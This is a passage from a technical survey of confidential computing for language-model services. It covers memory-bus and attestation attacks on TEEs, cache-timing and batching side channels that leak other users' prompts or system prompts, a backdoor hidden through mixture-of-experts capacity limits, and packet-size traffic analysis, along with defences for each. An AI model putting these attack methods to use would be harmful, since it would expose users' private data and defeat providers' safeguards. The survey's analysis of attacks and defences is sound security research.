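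Battering RAM is the only one of the three that alters traffic. An earlier attack, BadRAM (2024), made two addresses lead to the same place in memory, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on both attacks, says that Battering RAM bypasses those fixes. A check when the server starts will find nothing wrong, because the interposer begins redirecting protected addresses only when a switch is flipped, according to the Battering RAM team, quoted in The Hacker News (2025).

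WireTap uses a passive device. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the WireTap team built it from second-hand electronics. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain on TEEs, reports that the team extracted a signing key in less than 45 minutes. It also reports that the team used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX for privacy, and received a secret seed shared by the network's members.

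TEE.fail matters most for AI services because it works against the confidential VMs that NVIDIA's GPU confidential mode depends on. Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for such attacks at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000. Their device could monitor only one of the server's memory channels, so they modified the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel. The attack therefore requires both physical access to the server and control of the host, which an operator already has.

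Their main target was the key with which each Intel processor certifies its attestation keys. To sign something, the software picks a secret random number k and calculates with it a few bits at a time. It first fills a small table with possible values and then uses one entry for each group of bits. By matching ciphertexts, the researchers could tell which entry the software had used, and so which bits k contained. A signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, with

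s = (h + rd) / k,

where h is a hash of the signed message, d is the long-term key, and the arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime. Anyone who knows k can solve for d, so a single signature was enough. Processors with the latest updates were vulnerable too.

Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of AMD's Zen 5 processors, stops the hypervisor from reading a confidential VM's ciphertext, but it does not protect the wires between the processor and memory. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL inside a VM on such a processor. OpenSSL's signing code is constant-time, as AMD recommends for protection against software attacks by the host, but a repeated value still produces repeated ciphertext.

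The team stole keys rather than prompts, but repeated ciphertext can also expose a model's input. If a server wrote each new token's number, and nothing else, to the same block of memory, an observer could treat the recorded ciphertext much like a substitution cipher. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) cites CipherSteal, a 2025 attack that used repeated ciphertext to steal the inputs of neural networks in TEEs.

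### How a stolen processor key exposes GPU work

An attacker with the stolen Intel key can certify their own attestation key and use any computer, with or without a TEE, to sign a report. According to the Ritual engineer, the researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

An attacker who can forge the processor's report can also get around the GPU's report. Measured code in the confidential VM has to tie the GPU's report to the GPU doing the work, and if the processor's report is forged, that code may not be running at all. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running applications in TDX. They presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, and a front end for a language model passed NVIDIA's confidential computing checks while running without any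 TEE protection. They did not have to break the GPU's encryption or steal its keys.

If the clinic's service ran on Intel processors, a dishonest operator could use a stolen key to pass nearly all of the clinic's checks. The operator already has a TLS certificate in the provider's name. It can forge a report containing the expected measurement, the firmware version and the value that ties the report to the connection. The report could fail only the check that the provider has endorsed the chip, and only if the key came from a machine the provider had not endorsed.

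AMD keeps its attestation key out of main memory, so TEE.fail does not extract it directly. But an attacker who takes a server's TLS key from an AMD confidential VM can still mount the relay attacks on services that attest during the handshake.

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA aims to withstand basic physical attacks, including interposers on the PCIe and DDR memory buses, which should not be able to leak data or code. NVIDIA's own encryption covers the PCIe bus. For the VM's memory, Nertney and Mandakolathur refer to the protections of the processor's maker, which excludes memory interposers from its threat model. NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks, but it would be odd to count TEE.fail among them, because the attack is inexpensive and NVIDIA explicitly mentions DDR memory.

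An attacker might also target the unencrypted links between Hopper GPUs. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a commenter argues that a suitable analyser may be hard to obtain because NVLink is proprietary. People made a similar argument about memory buses when they thought the equipment cost $170,000.

### Should the vendors defend against this?

Intel and AMD accept the findings but say they never promised that their products would stop such attacks. Intel (2025) cited a 2021 paper in which it had described these limits, and did not plan to issue a public vulnerability entry for Battering RAM or WireTap. Intel takes the same position on the newer attack in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical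 attacks.

The objection to excluding physical attacks from the threat model is that operators can open their own servers, and users are told they need not trust operators. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the purpose of a TEE as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. That separation is incomplete if the user has to trust whoever runs the chip to keep interposers out. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the Confidential Computing Consortium's view that a TEE should withstand someone monitoring the wires between components.

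The vendors' approach is still defensible in a large data centre. The Ritual engineer describes Google's armed guards, biometric checks and surveillance, and argues that an interposer attack there would need several people, any of whom might reveal it. The engineer also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential VMs, as saying that removing the host from the trust boundary is a bad idea. In her view, confidential computing is meant to make it too expensive to force a provider to disclose customers' data.

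On this view, a TEE at a large cloud company protects users from remote intruders and from administrators who never enter the building, but not from the company as a whole. Users of a small hosting firm get less protection, since the person who runs the software may also have the key to the server room. The TEE.fail attack took only about 15 minutes.

### Evidence of where a machine stands

An ordinary attestation does not show who has physical possession of the machine. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential VMs, and the Ritual engineer points out that anyone can run it on a TDX machine in a basement and get a report that looks like one from Google's data centre. Several schemes add evidence of who holds the machine.

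| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AMD VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | SEV-SNP only; intended for cloud providers |
| Intel POE | The owner | Intel processors only |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Users must trust its physical security |
| DCEA | A cloud provider, through a TPM | Adds a security component that attackers can also target |
| Proof of Cloud | A group of independent organisations | People must inspect each machine |

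*TEE Anchor* and Intel's POE work similarly. The owner signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and the client checks that identifier against the one in the attestation. A stolen Intel key remains tied to the processor it came from, so an attacker cannot use a key from a machine elsewhere to impersonate one in an endorsed data centre. The extra check took about five milliseconds in tests of TEE Anchor. DCEA relies on a TPM (a separate security chip or its software equivalent), which takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce its evidence.

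Adoption of platform ownership endorsements is at an early stage. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposed a standard format in July. *Platform Ownership Endorsements* (Benny_Intel) announced a first tool, which extracts the identifiers that owners will sign. According to the Ritual engineer, Microsoft's Azure already signs evidence that a confidential VM runs on its machines, but Google did not do so for ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP virtual machines. Amazon's Nitro also provides signed evidence, but it does not encrypt memory, so it does not protect against an insider with physical access.

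Many blockchain networks had let anyone with a valid attestation join, which WireTap advises against. The Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response to the attacks already had further entry controls or added them afterwards. A list of approved operators keeps strangers' machines out, but users must trust whoever draws it up. A longer list does not make confidential data safer, because every operator that handles a prompt could leak it. It does help detect wrong results if several operators run the same work and compare their outputs.

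All of these schemes protect against someone who passes off their own machine as a trusted company's, but they don't stop that company from attaching an interposer itself. A user who accepts the evidence therefore still has to trust the operator, although the operator is identified and has a reputation to lose.

Revocation can limit the damage after an attacker steals a key, if someone notices the theft. A vendor must first receive a report of it and process that report, while an organisation using TEE Anchor can revoke its own certificate immediately. On Intel machines, a factory reset creates a new identifier, so attestation reports forged under the old one no longer match a current endorsement. But a reset does not change the memory encryption, and anyone who still has access to the server can steal the next key.

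### Stealing a key without opening the server

Guards and location evidence also work only if an attacker has to touch the machine. Shen and Qin showed that an attacker doesn't have to touch a machine that uses AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. Their attack requires control of the host's software and the ability to replace firmware, which an administrator can do remotely through the server's management computer.

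Each Milan chip holds a secret root seed. In simplified form, AMD derives a seed for every firmware version by hashing the one above it:

seed(v − 1) = H(seed(v)).

Firmware at version 10 can calculate the seeds for version 9 and below, but it cannot reverse the hash to get the seed for version 11. An attacker who breaks into old firmware therefore should not be able to sign reports that claim a newer version. Anyone who has the root seed, which is at the top of the chain, can calculate the seed for every version.

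Shen and Qin ran their own code on the chip's security processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. The root seed is stored in fuses, components that can change from 0 to 1 but not back. AMD had blocked software from reading these fuses but not from changing them. Setting a bit to 1 alters the chip's attestation key only if the bit was 0 before, so testing all 256 bits this way reveals the seed. The attacker can then forge a report for any firmware version, including one that fixes every known flaw.

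AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need to act because the attack depends on the flaw disclosed earlier. This reply is unconvincing because AMD introduced versioned keys so that reports from new firmware could be trusted despite flaws in old firmware, and the vulnerable boot code is permanently built into the chip. A client cannot recognise the forgery from the report, even when the provider has endorsed the chip, so the safest course is to refuse all Milan processors. Shen and Qin did not show that the attack works on later generations.

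Fabricked and StackWarp, two software attacks from 2026, also break SEV-SNP's protection of running VMs. AMD has issued firmware and microcode updates against attacks of this kind, and a client can normally require the new version numbers, but an attacker with a Milan chip's root seed can forge those as well.

### Stronger memory encryption

Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot repair the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update. Its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors offer an integrity mode, which stores a 28-bit tag with each 64-byte line of memory, so a forged line would pass by chance about once in 268 million attempts. Intel recommends this mode against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM. The tags take up space that memory normally uses to correct errors, so operators give up some reliability.

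The integrity mode has no counter, so an attacker who records a line and its tag can put both back later and they will still match. Fortanix, a security company, has told Intel about a potential attack using an interposer that can replay data. The tags also do not hide repeated values, so they would not prevent the dictionary attacks used in WireTap and TEE.fail. Intel's April 2026 technical paper still lists only partial confidentiality and no replay protection against physical attackers, with or without the integrity mode.

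Software can partly compensate. Intel suggests mixing random data into sensitive values and changing that data with every write, which takes extra storage. Adding random data only once makes the attacker's dictionary larger but does not remove it. Intel's method could be practical for a few signing keys but would be much harder to apply to everything a model server keeps in memory.

New hardware has not solved the problem either. DDRop, a physical attack on Intel TDX, followed in 2026. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks use its own Vera processors instead of Intel's or AMD's, but NVIDIA does not say in its description whether the same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory bus to remain practical for the foreseeable future. The Trustless TEE Initiative, a research effort, is working on openly designed chips that would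 resist physical attack, but its signing component alone is a four-year project.

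## Can one user of a shared model server learn about or affect another?

One customer can sometimes learn what another has typed, even without controlling the host or having physical access to the server. *Confidential Prompting* (Li, Gim and Zhong, 2024) points out that a standard confidential VM does not prevent this, because a malicious user can exploit flaws in the shared model server. Only the server software separates users from one another, so the TEE neither causes nor prevents such leaks. The clinic's attestation checks could all succeed while another customer learned a patient's diagnosis through the server's shared cache.

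### What a fast reply reveals

Prefix caching lets a model server start answering sooner when the opening of a prompt is already in the cache. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured the difference with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model running in vLLM on an A100 GPU. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds when a 2,119-token opening was new and 32.8 milliseconds when it was in the cache. If all users share the cache, a sender can infer from a fast reply that somebody else has recently sent the same opening.

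In vLLM, the hash that identifies each 16-token block j is

h_j = H(h_(j−1), tokens of block j).

The first block has no predecessor, so its hash depends only on its own tokens. The formula doesn't include a user, account or session identifier, so if two unrelated users send the same tokens, they get the same hashes, and the second user reuses the first user's KV cache.

The time difference is sometimes hard to measure. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found that the difference grows with the length of the shared opening and the size of the model. It shrinks on faster GPUs, and delays from queueing and batching can hide it on a busy server.

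### Guessing a form letter

Suppose the clinic uses the model to polish referral letters that all follow one template, and another customer knows everything in a letter except the diagnosis, which is one of ten. That customer can send ten versions of the letter, one for each diagnosis. Only the correct version matches the clinic's letter in the block that contains the diagnosis, so at most ten trials reveal it. If the template continues after the diagnosis, the correct version also matches all the later blocks, so its reply is even faster. Each guess gives only one clean reading, because the guess itself enters the cache and would produce a fast reply the second time.

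An attacker who knows none of the 16 tokens in a block has to guess them all together, since a hash gives no credit for a partly correct guess. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens there are

152,000¹⁶ ≈ 10⁸³

possibilities. Large blocks therefore protect free text well and forms badly. Addagada adds that an attacker who already has a particular account number can check it with a single request. Working through a list of known customers in this way would show which of them the service had handled recently.

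SGLang instead matches cached text token by token, using a tree whose branches continue earlier sequences. This lets an attacker guess unknown tokens one at a time. Guessing 16 tokens takes at most 16 × 152,000 ≈ 2.4 million attempts, and far fewer if the attacker uses a language model to try likely tokens first. vLLM had the same weakness when it allowed blocks of a single token, but Addagada reports that version 0.26.0 no longer allows them.

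### The attacks of 2024 and early 2025

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* that an attacker needs few guesses when a server matches cached text token by token. They attacked SGLang and could tell with 99% accuracy, from the reply time, whether one more token had matched. They used this to recover system prompts, the hidden instructions that an application's developer places before each user's text. The attack took about 111 queries per recovered token and had an average accuracy of 89.0%. To stop their own guesses from interfering, they sent batches of unrelated requests that pushed the old entries out of the cache.

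*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptPeek, another attack on SGLang, which relies on the order of replies rather than their exact timing. SGLang could sort its queue so that requests with the longest cached opening went first. PromptPeek submits many guesses at the victim's input and watches which one the server moves forward. In simulated services with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it recovered all or part of the victim's input 99% of the time when the attacker knew the template, and 95% of the time with no background knowledge. With a known template, 60 requests were enough to learn a person's gender, age, weight and height. A server that handles requests in order of arrival would not produce this signal, although it could still leak information through reply times.

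vLLM's larger blocks did not protect forms in practice either. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *InputSnatch*, filled in the template of a medical question-answering service and recovered the exact disease in 62% of cases, but the exact description of symptoms in only 13.5%. The gap is what the arithmetic would suggest, because diseases come from a limited list and people describe symptoms in their own words.

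Zheng and colleagues also attacked semantic caches, which store answers and return them when a new question is similar enough to an earlier one. In legal advice services, they extracted the meaning of 43% to 100% of cached questions, depending on the area of law. Semantic caches are easier to probe because a guess only has to resemble a cached question. The reported percentages cannot be used to rank the attacks, because the three teams recovered different information and assumed attackers with different prior knowledge.

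*From Models to Services* (2026) cites an audit of 17 providers from the second half of 2024, which detected prompt caching at eight and sharing across users at seven of those eight. According to Pennas and colleagues, OpenAI now keeps a separate cache for each organisation, Anthropic for each workspace and Microsoft's Azure for each subscription. vLLM added optional cache separation after the flaw was publicly listed as CVE-2025-46570, but it still shares the cache among all users by default. A confidential service that runs vLLM with default settings therefore has this leak, whatever its hardware.

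Separating users by account also fails when many people use one account. *KeyPooling* (2026) examines relays, companies that accept requests from their own customers and forward them to a model provider. If a relay forwards every request under one account, the provider cannot distinguish the customers and lets them share a cache.

### Reading the cache through other requests

*Where the Savings Go* shows why delaying a fast reply until it looks like a slow one isn't a sufficient countermeasure. Model servers process a limited number of tokens in each step and start the next step as soon as the last one ends. When the server skips some work for one request, all the requests queued behind it move up, even if the server delays that request's reply.

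Suppose a server can process up to 2,048 tokens per step. An attacker sends a 1,024-token guess, immediately followed by three unrelated requests of 600 tokens each. If the guess is not in the cache, the server must process 2,824 tokens, which takes two steps. If the guess is cached, the server has little more than the other 1,800 tokens to process and can finish in one step. The attacker requests one-token answers and counts the steps by how those answers cluster on arrival. The attacker does not need the reply to the guess itself.

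The study measures the attacker's success as an advantage, which is the probability that the attacker reports "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the probability that the attacker reports "cached" when it is not. An advantage of 1 means the attacker is always right, and 0 is no better than guessing. On an idle vLLM server, four requests gave an advantage of at least 0.985. With traffic replayed from a real service at up to half of one server's capacity, a single test still reached 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more.

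Counting steps makes the attack less sensitive to the queueing delays that hide ordinary timing differences. But it fails if someone else's request arrives in the middle of the attacker's burst. If other requests arrive at random at a rate of λ per second and the burst lasts w seconds, the chance that none interrupts is

p = e^(−λw).

Even a burst sent all at once lasts about 22 milliseconds on the GPU in the study, so with ten other requests per second, the chance that none arrives during the burst is about 80%. If a service spreads requests over several servers without regard to their caches, each test checks only the cache of the server it reaches. The attack can show whether someone has sent a particular text. Recovering an unknown text would take many such tests while the victim's blocks stayed in the cache.

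### Defences and what they still reveal

The simplest defence that works is a separate cache for each user. The server gives each user a secret value s, called a salt, and adds it to the first hash:

h₀ = H(s, tokens of block 0).

If the server adds a different salt for each user to the first hash, the same text produces different hashes for different users, because every later hash builds on the first. vLLM offers this as an optional setting. Addagada proposes deriving the salt from the user's verified identity and a key known only to the server, so that nobody can calculate another user's salt. A salt does not protect a semantic cache, which matches by similarity, so the operator has to give each user a separate index.

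Separate caches slow the server because it has to process shared prompt openings again for each user. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, found that the first token took 2.3–8.9% longer with a 13-billion-parameter model and 8.3–38.9% longer with a 70-billion-parameter one. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, reported a median increase of about 45% for a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load. The slowdown depends heavily on how much text users have in common. In the three collections of prompts that Chu and colleagues examined, reuse between users ranged from 9% to 63%.

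Several designs try to recover part of this loss. Addagada suggests adding the salt only at the block where private text begins, so that users still share common instructions. Someone has to decide where that block is, and Addagada tested the defences only in simulation.

Chu and colleagues' SafeKV tries to detect private text automatically. It treats every new block as private until a set of rules, then a small language model and, if necessary, a large one have classified it as safe to share. *CachePrune* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to individual tokens. In the prompts studied, a standard detector marked only 0.2% of the text as sensitive, so most of the cache could remain shared. Both systems can fail to protect private text that their detectors don't recognise. When Pennas and colleagues built their own version of SafeKV, it missed the secrets in about 3% of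 prompts, including sentences such as "I pick up insulin weekly", which reveals an illness without naming it.

Pennas and colleagues' own system, CacheSolidarity, records which user created each block and flags the block when another user reuses it, regardless of what the text means. After that, users can reuse the cache up to the flagged block but not another user's continuation of it. In the form-letter example, the flag would fall at the end of the common template, before the diagnosis. The system can't stop an attacker whose first guess is right, because no one has triggered the flag yet. It also doesn't protect secrets in the first block.

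Yan and Zhang's Mirage keeps the whole cache shared and counts how many different continuations users try after a sensitive opening. Once the count passes a limit, Mirage delays replies so that they look as if nothing had been cached. It delays every token by the same amount, so the gaps between tokens stay natural.

| Defence | Reported cost or benefit | Remaining leak |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache per user | First token 2–45% later in the tests above | None between accounts, but people within one account can probe each other |
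| Salt at the first private block | Estimated to keep 93% of the time saved with a 2,000-token common opening | Whether someone recently sent the common opening |
| SafeKV | Up to 2.66 times the throughput of designs that isolate users | Private text that the detector misses |
| CachePrune | First token up to 4.5 times sooner than without sharing | Missed private text, and details that an attacker infers from the rest |
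| CacheSolidarity | Up to 30% lower latency than separate caches | Correct first guesses, secrets in the first block, and the flags |
| Mirage | Up to 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches | The first guesses, before the limit |

The flags in CacheSolidarity leak information because they depend on what other users have sent. *Where the Savings Go* reports reading them with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98. CacheSolidarity can also switch off its protection when ordinary reply times no longer distinguish cached text from new text, as on a busy server. It may do this too readily, because an attacker who counts steps doesn't rely on those times.

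The step-counting attack also defeated defences that disguise only the fast reply, with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang. Mirage should have the same weakness, because it holds back one user's reply while the GPU moves on early to the next request. Its limit on guesses also works better against someone reconstructing a long secret than against someone confirming a single fact. Random delays do little unless they are very long. Noise of about 20 milliseconds left the attacker's advantage above 0.98, and reducing that advantage to 0.1 on an idle server took average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response.

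These failures have a common cause. If a user gets a faster answer because someone else sent the same text, the speed reveals that someone did. *Where the Savings Go* proves that if a defence limits an attacker's advantage to ε, the benefit a user can draw from text written by k other accounts is at most of the order of k × ε. With no leakage, users gain nothing from each other's text, and only the provider can benefit, by doing less work while releasing answers as late as it would without sharing. This is possible in principle on a single server, but the provider would have to pad every step that might contain cached text.

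The study therefore recommends a separate cache for each group of people who trust one another. For example, the clinic's staff could share a cache that its neighbours could not use. The application that has the group information must pass it to the model server. A confidential service could include this cache setting in its measured configuration so the clinic's software could check it before sending notes.

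### When other users' tokens change an answer

Users of one server can also affect each other through the batch. Besides the small numerical effects of batching, some mixture-of-experts models allow a much stronger influence. The risk arises when the server limits how many tokens each expert may process at once. If each token goes to k of n experts and the batch contains N tokens, the limit is typically

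capacity = k × C × N / n,

where C is a margin that the operator chooses. When an expert is full, the server may drop further tokens, meaning that they skip that expert and continue to the next layer without its contribution. Whether a user's token gets its preferred expert then depends on what other people have sent.

*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) demonstrated this in a small experiment with Mixtral-8×7B. A batch held eight prompts of 12 tokens, or 96 tokens in total, and each token could use two of eight experts. With C = 1.6, each expert had room for 2 × 1.6 × 96 / 8 ≈ 38 tokens. The victim's prompt asked for 1 + 1, and the attacker controlled the other seven. The attacker changed tokens at random and kept the changes that made the correct answer less likely. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens filled one expert completely, one of the victim's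 tokens lost its place, and the model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1.

The correct answer was only slightly more likely than the wrong one, with a probability of 25.9% against about 20%. The attacker also placed the victim's prompt last in the batch, where it was most vulnerable. The attack failed when each expert had room for at least half of the tokens, or when the server shuffled the order of the prompts.

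The same competition for places can expose a prompt. In *expert-choice routing*, each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it, up to its capacity. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which the batch is arranged so that a secret token and the attacker's guess compete for an expert's last place. If the guess is right, the two tokens have the same score, and the place goes to whichever comes first in the batch. Otherwise their scores differ, and the order makes no difference. The attacker therefore runs the batch in both orders and checks whether the model's output for the guess changes.

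The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages, using about 100 queries per token. The messages were common English words spelled out in single letters, and the model was the first two layers of Mixtral with a modified router. The attacker needed a copy of the model, had to control the position of every prompt, and had to make the victim's message appear in the same batch repeatedly. Ordinary customers of a commercial service don't have that much control.

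Current servers for language models mostly lack the conditions for either attack. Mixtral's default code sets no capacity limit, so both teams had to alter the model. vLLM and SGLang generally run each token through all the experts the router picks for it. Operators who add a limit to save memory or balance the load would reintroduce the risk.

The limit remains common in models that process images. *Capacity Overflow* (2026) describes how a dishonest supplier could use it to hide a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. The supplier trains one expert to cancel the backdoor. The model then behaves well in tests, where no expert fills up, but large batches can fill that expert, so some tokens skip it and the harmful behaviour can appear. Attesting the model's weights would not reveal this, because they are the same in both cases. An auditor would have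 to test the model with batches as large as those in the live service.

### Separating users inside the confidential VM

A salt protects users only if the model server applies it correctly. An attacker who takes over the server can read all the prompts in its memory. The operating system inside the confidential VM can separate users more strongly by giving each one a process whose memory other processes cannot read.

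In Li and colleagues' system, Petridish, each user's process holds only that user's prompt and its KV cache, while a shared service process generates tokens for everyone. Giving every process its own copy of the model would soon fill the GPU, since an 80-gigabyte H100 has room for only three copies of a 13-billion-parameter model.

The user's process carries out the prefill, using a read-only copy of the weights that all processes share in GPU memory. It passes the first token of the answer to the service process, which then needs some way to take the prompt into account without seeing it. In each layer, a model consults earlier tokens by computing an average over them, with more weight on the relevant ones. This average can be split into two parts. The service process sends the user's process a query, a list of numbers that describes what the newest token is looking for. The user's process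 returns the average over the prompt, A_in, with its total weight g_in. The service process calculates the average over the answer so far, A_out, with total weight g_out, and combines them:

A = (g_in A_in + g_out A_out) / (g_in + g_out).

If the prompt has a total weight of 3 and the answer so far has a total weight of 1, the result is three quarters of A_in plus one quarter of A_out. This equals the average computed over everything at once, so the split involves no approximation. The service process can still batch most of the work for different users. Because the prompts' KV caches stay in separate processes, one user cannot test for another's prompt by looking for cache hits. But the processes compete for the same GPU, so one user's activity may affect another's speed.

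On an H100 in confidential mode, Petridish had about one fifth of the latency of a design in which each process ran its own model, but it was still much slower than an ordinary shared server. The processes exchanged data through the CPU, so confidential mode encrypted and decrypted the data on each transfer. Turning that mode off cut the total latency to about a third. The tests covered up to 32 users with prompts and answers of at most 512 tokens, far shorter than a set of medical notes can be.

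Users have to trust the processor and GPU, the Linux kernel inside the VM, NVIDIA's driver and a program called the Process Controller, which starts the processes and restricts their network access. All of this software is open source, and users can check through attestation that it matches the published code. The model server can stay secret because it runs without special privileges. But the Linux kernel's source code takes a lot of work to read, and a flaw in it could remove the separation between users.

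Petridish also assumes that the company running the model is "honest but curious", meaning that it follows the procedure but may try to learn from what it sees. A dishonest service process could choose its queries to extract more of the prompt, or insert an instruction such as "repeat the prompt" into the answer it is generating. Li and colleagues argue that a company would avoid this to protect its reputation and that users' processes could detect it. But separation is partly meant to guard against intruders who take over the service process, and they have less reason to protect the company's reputation.

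The service process also has access to every answer in full. Li and colleagues cite research in which attempts to reconstruct real prompts from answers mostly failed, but an attacker doesn't always need the original wording. If the clinic asked for a summary of a patient's notes, the answer would contain the most sensitive facts.

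## What do the size and timing of encrypted responses reveal?

An answer leaves the TEE as a series of small encrypted messages. The host, an internet provider or someone on the clinic's Wi-Fi can record how large each packet is and when it arrives, because TLS hides what a message says but not how long it is. With the usual ciphers,

size of ciphertext = size of plaintext + C,

where C is a small constant. The user's request reveals its length in the same way, but the answer reveals more because it arrives in many pieces.

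### From word lengths to packet lengths

Suppose the answer begins "You may have a cold." A typical tokenizer cuts this into five words and a full stop, and attaches each space to the word after it. If the server sends one token at a time and each message carries 100 bytes of formatting and encryption overhead, the packets have these sizes:

| Token | You | may | have | a | cold | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
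| Characters, with space | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Bytes in packet | 103 | 104 | 105 | 102 | 105 | 101 |

An observer can subtract 100 from each packet's size to get the length of every token. The lengths alone do not identify the words, since "You can take a bath." produces the same six packet sizes. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) calculated that "She has a … and a …" has nearly 800,000 possible completions when the first missing noun has four letters and the second has five.

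Weiss and colleagues narrowed down the possible texts by training language models to translate token lengths into text. One model predicted the first sentence of an answer, and a second predicted each later sentence using the previous prediction as context. Training on sample answers from the target service also helped, because AI assistants tend to reuse phrases. The attack accurately reconstructed 29% of answers and identified the topic of 55%, though later papers such as *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) give 27% and 53%. Token lengths leaked from 11 of the 16 services that Weiss and colleagues examined, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude.

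Cloudflare fixed its AI services in March 2024, and other providers later began to pad their messages or put several tokens in each. *SkillWatermark* (2026) concludes that these changes have made the original attack ineffective. But an observer can identify a conversation's topic from a less detailed signal.

### Picking out a topic

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried to detect a single topic chosen in advance. The two Microsoft researchers asked 28 commercial models whether money laundering is legal, using 100 different wordings and repeating each 100 times, and also sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and arrival times of the packets, then tested them on 20 wordings they had held back.

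Precision is the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. The main score, AUPRC, summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing would have scored about 50% in this test. The best classifier scored above 98% for 12 of the 28 models in the paper's results table, although the accompanying text gives 17. Amazon's Nova Lite was the most resistant, at 71.2%.

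Surveillance of real traffic is harder because few people ask about any one topic. If one conversation in 10,000 concerns it, and the classifier has recall r and wrongly flags a fraction f of the others, then

precision ≈ r / (r + 10,000f).

McDonald and Bar Or project that for 17 models, an observer could catch 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision, but the test was too small to establish this. To be right even half the time at 20% recall, the observer can raise at most one false alarm per 50,000 unrelated conversations, and the test contained several times fewer than 50,000. At 50% recall, the projected precision for four of these models falls to 10.5%, which is what a single false alarm among about 2,340 conversations would produce. A projection of 100% therefore means only that the classifier raised no false alarms in the test. Microsoft's own announcement, *Whisper Leak*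 (2025), also warns that these figures are projections. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no sign that anyone had used the attack in practice.

*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a text-recovery attack that obtained about 70% of the information in each conversation on average, despite several providers' defences. The attacker first uses the same service as a customer and stores many conversations with their packet patterns. Given a victim's pattern, the attacker looks up the most similar stored conversations and has a language model write text that fits the observed lengths. The attacker then sends these guesses to the service and keeps those whose patterns are closest to the victim's. The tests used medical and legal questions built from structured data, with ten possible topics in each field, so they represent a clinic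 that fills in forms fairly well but free conversation poorly.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models on their own server. From the packets, they identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and which of six kinds of request the user had made, such as summarising or writing code, with up to 76.7% accuracy. Using only the answer's packets, they identified the kind of request with 67.4% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The exchanges came from only 60 prompts, so the results may not carry over to more varied traffic.

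### Speed as a signal

Padding every token to the same length would hide the lengths of words but not the model's uneven speed. Much of the unevenness comes from speculative decoding, a common way of generating text faster. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model accepts the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects, which it replaces with its own. If it rejects the third of four drafted tokens, the step produces three tokens, two from the draft and one correction. The small model then drafts again from that point.

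The number of accepted tokens depends on how predictable the text is. A small model can count from 1 to 50 as well as a large one, but it can't predict which random numbers the large model will choose. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model accepted 56.5% of drafted tokens in chat and 51.8% in mathematics. If every drafted token had the same chance α of acceptance, a step with four drafted tokens would produce an average of

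1 + α + α² + α³ + α⁴

tokens, including the one that the large model adds. This comes to 2.17 for chat and 2.00 for mathematics, so a 400-token answer would take about 185 steps in one case and 200 in the other. The averages are close, but the order of long and short steps also follows the text and gives an observer much more to work with.

In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) used the time between packets to infer what a user had asked. With GPT-3.5, they could distinguish a request for the first 50 numbers from one for 50 random numbers 94.7% of the time. With Claude 3 Opus, the same method was right only 60% of the time, because the server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. When they also used packet sizes to count the tokens, they were right every time.

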